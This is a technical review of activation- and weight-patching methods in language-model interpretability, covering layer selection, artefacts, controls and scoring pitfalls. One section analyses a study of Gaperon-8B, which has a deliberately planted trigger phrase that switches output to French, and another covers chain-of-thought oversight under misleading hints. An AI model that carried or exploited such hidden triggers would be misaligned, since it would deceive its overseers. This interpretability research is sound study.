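Liu also reports that patching all 16 layers in Llama recovers 100%, and cites this as confirmation that the layers are causally sufficient. The architecture guarantees this result, because the last token is the same in both prompts and gets information about the other tokens only through attention. If all its attention outputs are clean, its MLP outputs and final state must be clean too. The informative result is that patching only a few layers comes close to full recovery.

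Ranking layers individually does not reliably find the best group. Liu tested all 560 sets of three layers in Pythia. On the prompts used for this search, layers 7, 8 and 11 recovered the most, at 125.4%, and layers 7, 10 and 11 came second, at 113.5%. Layer 8 recovers less than 11% by itself, so replacing layer 10 with a layer that looks much weaker improved the result. Most sets recovered little (the mean was 18.0%), but all of the top ten included layer 7, so it is a fairly safe choice as an important layer in Pythia. In Llama, the five layers span more than half the network, and no single number describes them well.

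### Freezing an entity and searching for paths

Hochman and colleagues examine how much processing an entity needs before a model can answer a question about it. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Their basic operation, called a lock, takes the state at the entity's tokens after one layer and feeds it into every later layer at those tokens. The entity's state then stops changing, while the model processes the other tokens as usual. Unlike the held patches above, which replay each layer's own state, a lock reuses the state from one layer.

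The earliest lock that preserved the correct answer came at layer 4.61 on average in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen. In Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, Agarwal found that patching the entity token worked until about layer 20. These results are compatible because the entity's tokens seem to need little processing after the first few layers, but the last token still depends on them much later. An experimenter intervening on the same tokens could therefore report either layer 5 or layer 20 as the depth of factual recall.

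Hochman and colleagues conclude that the attribute, such as "German", is fully available at the lock layer. The lock does not establish this, because all the later layers still run at the last token and could retrieve "German" from a state that only identifies Angela Merkel.

The next step is to find which early layers the entity needs. In the paper's worked example, a lock works from layer 9, and the search proceeds as follows.

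1. Feed the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly into a later layer, skipping the ones before it. At the skipped layers, give the name's tokens their states from the Bill Gates prompt, so that any token attending to them there receives information about Gates.
2. Keep the longest jump after which the model still answers "German". A jump to layer 5 fails, but a jump to layer 4 works.
3. Repeat from the output of layer 4. The longest successful jump now leads to layer 8.
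4. Stop when a lock on the latest output is enough to give the answer.

The layers that remain form a path. To find an alternative path for the same fact, Hochman and colleagues ran the search again without requiring it to end by the original lock layer. They found a different path for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

| Average | LLaMA, original path | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, original path | Qwen, alternative |
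|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Number of steps, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Size of skip, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Last layer, without Gates-type states | 4.65 | 17.73 | 8.02 | 20.87 |

When a path has gaps, a range such as "layers 1 to 8" can include layers that are unnecessary for the fact. In Qwen, 78.6% of the original paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in LLaMA. For most facts in LLaMA, the original path was an unbroken run of early layers.

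The alternative paths make it harder to name a single depth. For the same facts and tokens, processing in LLaMA ends on average at layer 4.61 or 13.93, depending on where the search has to stop. In the version in the table's last row, the skipped layers receive the latest state from the path instead of a state from another entity, and the alternative paths end three to four layers later. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information from the other entity forces the model to compute the attribute earlier. The search is also biased toward long jumps, so it tends to choose late layers when it can.

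It is also unclear whether the model uses these deeper paths without intervention, as Hochman and colleagues acknowledge. An alternative path shows only that the later layers can perform the computation. But it weakens null results, because disrupting one of two sufficient paths may leave the answer unchanged.

Other tokens apparently take information from the entity before the end of the original path, while the entity's state is still forming. When Hochman and colleagues inserted the path's final state into all later layers but gave the entity counterfactual states in all earlier ones, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.05%. In about half of LLaMA's original paths, at least one layer had to pass clean information to later tokens as well as transform the entity's own state.

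These results support reporting a set of layers together with the intervention used to find it. They may also help explain why the best layers for editing a fact often differ from those that patching identifies. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit could succeed at any stage the fact has to pass through, even if the model doesn't store it there.

### Moving weights instead of activations

Residual-stream patches carry the results of all earlier computation. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that activation patching therefore cannot show whether a component extracts new information or passes on information from earlier layers. Adding layers to the patch does not remove this ambiguity. Their method moves selected weights, instead of activations, between versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning.

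A short identity shows the difference. Let F be the function that a component computes and x its input, in the old and new versions of the model. Patching the component's output from the new version into the old one changes that output by

F_new(x_new) − F_old(x_old) = [F_new(x_old) − F_old(x_old)] + [F_new(x_new) − F_new(x_old)].

The first bracket is the change due to the component's own weights, which is exactly what moving those weights would produce. The second is the change due to the component's input. If fine-tuning did not change a component's weights, moving them has no effect, even if patching the component's output has a large one.

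The two methods can be the same when they patch whole layers, as in Laubrock's all-position exchanges. Nief and colleagues' method is more flexible because it can use different weights at different tokens.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned four models on made-up facts about which actors appeared together in films. They then used the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the others, and checked whether the correct actor was among the five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token almost matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places gave accuracy near zero. In some cases, one of the two places alone was enough.

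The fine-tuned weights at the last token alone could retrieve the new fact, even though the original weights had processed the actor's name and its state therefore could not contain that fact. In Gemma and Llama, most of this ability came from the attention output matrices and MLPs in the last quarter of the network. So at least for facts learned in fine-tuning, a model can look up an answer late, from a state that only identifies the entity, which is important for interpreting the lock experiment. GPT-2 XL relied more on the other route and performed fairly well even without fine-tuned weights at the last token.

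In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared activation patching with weight patching on the same behaviour. They moved either activations or weights from instruction-tuned Llama models into their base versions, one attention head or MLP neuron at a time. They scored each change by how far it shifted an internal state of the base model towards a direction associated with following a given instruction. In Llama-3.2-3B, with an instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching mainly selected attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly selected neurons in the early layers.

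In follow-up tests, disabling a few of the selected heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Restoring the selected early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are likely sources of the fine-tuned behaviour and that the heads collect and route their signals. If they are right, activation patching alone would have placed the source one stage too late.

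However, the comparison somewhat favours neurons. The researchers moved all of each neuron's weights but only each head's query and output weights, because several heads can share keys and values. A head could therefore score too low if fine-tuning mainly changed its keys or values. The early neurons also had threshold-like effects as a group, so moving one at a time may miss neurons that matter only together, just as single-token patches can miss tokens that matter only together.

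Moving weights gives components inputs that they did not encounter in training, and Nief and colleagues found that their mixed models sometimes gave most of the probability to common words such as "the". Testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for a 13B one. A gradient-based estimate takes seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons overlap with those from the exact method by only 80% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger.

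Weight-based methods can show which changed weights are enough to produce a difference between two versions of a model. They do not identify mechanisms that both versions share, even if the behaviour depends on them. If a base model can already write in capitals and fine-tuning only teaches it when to do so, moving weights will identify what triggers the capitals but not the mechanism that writes them. These methods also cannot determine which of Hochman and colleagues' paths LLaMA normally uses to recall Merkel's mother tongue. That would take a second version of LLaMA with the same architecture that had not learned the fact, and for most facts from pretraining no such version exists.

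## Artefacts, controls and reporting

Two patch scopes can give different curves because of how a model moves information between tokens. The curves can also differ because the experimenter copied states from the wrong place, because a mixture of two runs behaves like neither run, or because of how the score converts logits into percentages. Scanning many sites can also produce peaks by chance. Recent studies contain examples of all these problems, and most of the checks for them take little work.

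### States copied from the wrong place

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, compared runs in which a question is followed by a right or a wrong answer. For a question about whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away, the correct run appends "Drive" and the incorrect run "Walk". Marín copied states from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time, and measured the recovery of the correct word's logit. The last row of the table shows the result that a correct patch has to produce.

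| Model | Middle layers | Late layers | Control questions, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Any model, correct patch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Marín excludes StableLM-2 as an artefact, arguing that a valid patch cannot recover the answer at the first layer and that recovery (R) cannot legitimately exceed 1. The first argument is wrong for this experiment. The two prompts differ only in their last token, so all the earlier states already match. Copying the last token's state, or every state, turns the incorrect run into the correct one, so R must be 1 at every layer, for every question. At the input to the first layer, for example, the patch replaces "Walk" with "Drive". Recovery above 1 is legitimate in many experiments, but it can't occur in this one.

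All three models fail by this standard, though StableLM-2 comes closest. Its averages above 1 and large spread between questions suggest a fault. Marín's explanation, that the code took source states from the wrong layer, may well be right. The near-zero results for LLaMA-2 and Mistral are further from the required value, yet Marín calls these two models cleanly interpretable and uses them as evidence against a single-layer mechanism. Their results can't support that conclusion until someone explains why the patch failed to transfer a difference that it should have transferred completely.

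One possible cause is that the runs contained whole sentences instead of single words, since the paper's sample answers are sentences such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." The runs would then differ at many positions and often in length, so R would not have to be 1 throughout. However, R for a patch at the position where the model computes the score would still have to approach 1 towards the last layer, and the late-layer averages show no such trend.

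Two quick tests would have exposed the problem. Copying a run's states into the same run must leave the output unchanged, and copying every state from the clean run must reproduce the clean output. A wrong layer index usually makes both tests fail. Marín's corrected code records and inserts states through the same mechanism, which prevents this kind of mismatch.

### Prompts of different lengths

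In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study medical vision-language models that follow a misleading sentence instead of the image. The prompts with and without the sentence can differ in length, so matching tokens by position number would pair unrelated words. Zhu and colleagues therefore match tokens by their distance from the answer position and patch only the nearest ones. They compare windows of 2 to 32 tokens with a patch of the full sequence.

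They choose the eight-token window because it scores highest on a measure they call robustness. To compute it, they rescale each window's layer curve to run from 0 to 1, then take the median of the five curves at each layer. A window's robustness is 1 minus its curve's average distance from that median. The table gives the results for Hulu-Med-4B, a medical model with 36 layers.

| Tokens patched | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | All |
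|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.929 | 0.951 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.826 | 0.747 |
| Average change between layers, before rescaling | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

The measure is biased towards eight tokens because eight is the middle of the five window sizes. If the rescaled curves change steadily as the window grows, the median at every layer is the eight-token curve, which scores 1 by construction. Robustness does fall on both sides of eight in all six models. With windows of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens, the same measure could easily have peaked at 32.

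The robustness measure is also biased against the full-sequence patch. Zhu and colleagues leave that patch out of the median, so its curve can't influence the consensus it is compared with. A correct whole-position patch also gives a flat curve, and rescaling stretches any small fluctuations to fill the range from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, the full-sequence curve was much flatter than the eight-token curve, so its low robustness is weak evidence that misaligned tokens spoiled it.

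A narrow window is still a sensible choice, since a whole-position patch could not have located the effect anyway. Pairs of equal length would test for misalignment directly. They should be easy to find, because Zhu and colleagues have a second version of each inserted sentence, one that supports the right answer. If the full-sequence patch removes the whole effect in those pairs but not in pairs of unequal length, alignment is the problem.

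The endpoint identities also affect how to read the chosen curve. The window includes the answer position, so for one-token answers, patching it after the last layer must remove the whole effect. Any model must therefore have high scores at the end of the network, but Zhu and colleagues attribute those in layers 32 to 35 of Hulu-Med to "distributed output formation".

### Mixtures that neither run contains

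Patching can create states that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes that a model's natural states can form, swapping coordinates between states will eventually produce one outside the shape. For example, if the natural states lie on a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The paper also finds that three widely used intervention methods move states away from their natural distribution.

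Patching only some token positions mixes whole vectors from two runs, so the model's response can depend on what the unpatched tokens contain.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) study Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a trigger during training. When an English prompt ends with a particular nine-token Latin phrase, the model continues in French. In the corrupted run, random noise replaces the embeddings of the nine tokens. The score is the average logit of French words minus that of English words.

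Patching all nine tokens recovers about 100% from layer 0 onward. The architecture guarantees this result because the nine tokens are the entire changed region, though Kulumba and colleagues take it as confirmation that the embeddings contain the trigger information. Patching only the last token gives a curve that rises mainly between layers 3 and 7, as attention moves information about the phrase to that token.

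Kulumba and colleagues then repeated some of the patches with common English words in place of the noise. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two kinds of corruption gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. At layer 3, last-token recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words, although the restored state was the same. They suggest that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read the other trigger tokens, and that noise at those tokens prevents the heads from working normally.

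Part of the difference comes from the baseline. The median score is about 5.5 in the clean run, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with words. A patched score of −0.84 would give R = 0.01 with the noise baseline but R = 0.20 with the word baseline. The baseline can't explain the remaining difference, from 0.20 to 0.47, so the model must respond differently to the two mixtures.

The choice of corruption changes the apparent depth. Kulumba and colleagues say the curve is steepest at layers 4 to 5 under both methods. But with English words, recovery is already almost halfway at layer 3, so a threshold of 0.4 would place the onset at layer 3 or earlier.

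Component patches can produce a similar problem. When Kulumba and colleagues inserted clean MLP outputs at the last token, layers 5 to 30 gave negative recoveries of 5% to 20%. They attribute these to the mismatch between a clean output and its corrupted surroundings. That is plausible, but the recoveries would also be negative if the MLPs suppressed French. Noising the same outputs in the clean run would help to distinguish the two explanations, because removing the MLPs' clean contributions should raise the French score if they suppress French.

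*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that automatically checks for unnatural states. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the component's usual distribution, adjusting for how much that distribution varies in each direction. The library classes an unusual activation as harmless if it changes the output by less than 10% of the original difference, and as pernicious otherwise.

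Checking the patched states for unusual activations could miss the most important mixtures of patched and unpatched states. A state copied from an ordinary prompt looks normal by itself, even if it makes no sense next to its neighbours. The check would work better on the states that later layers compute from the mixture. Even then, an unusual state is only a warning of a possible artefact, since a patch that transfers a real mechanism can also have a large effect through an unusual state.

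### Whether the clean state matters

A patch can restore an answer by disrupting whatever caused the wrong one, without supplying relevant information. Tai (2026), in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, tested this on school maths problems preceded by misleading text that makes the model give a wrong final answer. Tai replaced one layer's state at the first generated token and let the model write the rest of its solution. The clean source was a run on the same problem without the misleading text.

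The table gives the share of correct answers restored in Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. The patches were at layer 16 for misleading worked examples and at layer 14 for a misleading puzzle.

| Source of the inserted state | Misleading examples (30 problems) | Misleading puzzle (60 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, same layer | 63% | 38% |
| Random numbers with a matching spread | 23% | 47% |
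| Zeros | 37% | 33% |
| Clean run, half as deep | 10% | 57% |

With misleading examples, clean states did 40 percentage points better than random ones (95% interval 17 to 60), so the content of the state evidently matters. With the puzzle, clean states did 8 points worse than random ones (interval from 22 points worse to 5 points better). Tai rightly calls this a failure to detect an advantage, not proof that clean and random states are equivalent. But the interval makes a large advantage unlikely. A researcher who tried only clean states would have reported a 38% recovery and probably concluded that layer 14 carries the correct solution.

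The question is still in the prompt, so the model can work out the answer again once something interrupts the puzzle's influence. Another of Tai's experiments supports this explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting a state from one fixed, unrelated problem restored the right answer in 55% of 31 cases, compared with 61% for the same problem's clean state, 39% for random numbers and 16% for zeros. The unrelated state could not have contained the answers, but it may have supplied something more general, such as the normal state of a model starting a solution.

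The 57% result for a clean state from layer 7 is harder to explain. In the paper's own layer sweep, the band of layers where patches work is 12 to 14, which conflicts with Tai's suggestion that it includes layer 7.

Random states can also do damage that a recovery score doesn't measure. In a smaller test with the puzzle in Llama3, Tai applied the patches to 20 problems that the model had answered correctly without any misleading text. Random numbers made 35% of these answers wrong and zeros made 55% wrong, while the unrelated problem's state did no harm. The same-problem clean state couldn't do any harm, because the patch replaced that state with itself.

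States taken from other runs are therefore often better controls than noise. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches the last token of runs that are producing a false answer and uses two controls of this kind. One uses a state from a correct run on a different prompt, to test whether any normal-looking state is enough. The other uses a state from a different false run on the same prompt, to test whether replacing the state has an effect even when the source is also wrong.

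An experimenter comparing two scopes needs these controls for both. Replacing the states at 30 tokens with unrelated ones will usually disturb a model more than replacing the state at one token. If any move away from the wrong answer counts as a success, the wider patch could score better only because it disturbs the model more.

### Scores that exaggerate or hide an effect

Recovery (R) is unstable when the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is small, as Kulumba and colleagues found with a control that puts the nine trigger tokens in random order. The shuffled trigger rarely produces French, so the two scores are almost the same, at around −0.76 and −1.01, and a random change of 0.1 would shift R by 0.4. In the main experiment, where the gap is about 6.4, the same change would shift R by less than 0.02. Kulumba and colleagues therefore plotted the control in logits, where its curve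 is flat.

Averaging recovery over prompt pairs can give a pair with a small gap a large influence on the mean. Suppose a patch closes 5 units of a 10-unit gap in one pair, and moves the score by −0.4 in another pair with a gap of 0.1. The recoveries are 0.5 and −4, and their mean is −1.75. Dividing the total movement by the total gap gives 4.6/10.1 = 0.46, which describes the patch much better.

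Some researchers limit the damage by clipping each recovery R to the range from 0 to 1, but this biases the average. If a patch has no real effect and noise makes R equal to −0.5 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, the average is 0 before clipping and 0.25 after.

This bias may affect the results of Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a note saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. They copied states from runs without the note into runs with it, and compared questions where the note changed the model's answer with controls where it did not. The score, R, was the clipped recovery of the margin between the right answer and the professor's answer, and was set to 0 if the gap was practically zero.

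When the note changes the answer, it opens a large gap between the margins with and without it. In the controls, this gap is probably smaller, and in some cases it could have the opposite sign. Noise would then push more of the control recoveries to 0 or 1, and clipping would raise their average. Li and colleagues therefore warn that a lower average in the changed cases does not show that the mechanism is weaker there. Comparing the logit shifts would avoid dividing by the gap.

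Large values can be misleading too. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swaps a word's state between two contexts. It then divides the change in the model's output by the difference between the two original outputs, measuring both as KL divergence. The results span several orders of magnitude, so the paper averages their logarithms, and it treats values far above 1 as strong causal influence. But a patch that fully reproduced the output of the context it came from would score about 1. A much larger value means either that the original outputs were nearly the same or that the patch pushed the model towards an output that neither context would produce.

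### Peaks found by searching

A finer patch scope gives experimenters more sites to test, which makes it more likely that they will find a peak by chance. Li and colleagues scanned 144 sites, covering six layers and the last 24 token positions, using 33 changed cases and 33 controls. They looked for sites where patching restored more of the margin in the changed cases than in the controls. They found a positive difference in the scan, but the difference was negative when they patched the selected sites together, and also when they chose sites on some cases and tested them on others. None of their four other patching tests showed a positive difference.

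If the 144 sites were independent and had no real effect, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level would be 99.9%. For a sweep of the last token over the same six layers, the chance would be 26%. Neighbouring sites give similar results, so the true figures are lower, but the finer grid is still more likely to produce a false peak. Comparing the best of 144 single-token patches with one wide patch therefore favours the single tokens.

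The scan also covered only the last 24 positions. The note about the professor is far from these positions, before the question, and has no counterpart in the clean prompt. The negative results therefore do not show how the note's influence travels through the earlier tokens.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes treating a recovery score as an estimate, with a stated set of prompts and patches that it is meant to represent. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple interval that holds at a chosen confidence level 1 − δ is the average plus or minus

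√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent cases. With 33 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.24. Dividing δ by 144, to allow for a search over 144 sites, widens it to 0.36. These bounds are cautious, but they show how little 33 cases can establish about any one site in a large grid. Asiaee also gives wider intervals that remain valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing. All these intervals need a bounded score, which is why Asiaee clips recovery. Researchers can use the clipped score for the interval and still publish the unclipped values.

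For each model and type of misleading text, Tai repeatedly split the problems in half, used one half to select every layer with a recovery of at least 30%, and used the other half to measure how much better those layers did than the rest.

| Setting | Advantage of the selected layers on new problems | Splits in which both halves had the same best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle | 33 points | 33% |
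| Llama3-8B, examples | 45 points | 0% |
| Llama3-8B, puzzle | 18 points | 49% |

The single best layer often changed between runs, although the bands of layers were stable. In Qwen, the best layer for the puzzle was 26 in the main experiment, which used 4-bit weights, and 20 in a 16-bit version. Different random seeds gave layers 18, 20 and 26. A difference of a few layers between the peaks of two patch scopes would therefore mean very little in this setting.

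### A procedure for comparing scopes

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, unrelated source states and new families of prompts. When comparing patch scopes, one could run the checks in this order.

1. List the exact token positions, layers and direction of each patch, and say whether "layer 12" means the input or the output of block 12. For the mother-tongue pair, an entry might read "residual stream after each block, positions 5 and 6, from the Merkel run into the Gates run".
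2. Copy a run's states into itself and confirm that nothing changes. Then copy every position from the clean run and confirm that R = 1 at all layers, and check the fixed endpoints of the narrower patches. A failure at this stage has to be fixed before anyone interprets a curve.
3. Plot the changed-region and last-token curves together, along with the curve for each one's complement patched in the same direction. If a scope and its complement both recover little, or both recover most of the gap, the two interact.
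4. At layers where the changed region and the last token both recover little, patch all the tokens between them as a group. If that restores the answer, divide the group into smaller parts to find which tokens matter.
5. Repeat the patches with random states and with states from unrelated prompts, using the same positions and layers. A second kind of corrupted prompt will show whether the result depends on the particular mixture.
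6. Choose promising layers and tokens on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. If the best layer changes from sample to sample, report a range.
7. Publish the clean, corrupted and patched scores in logits next to the unclipped recoveries, and state how many pairs had too small a gap to use.
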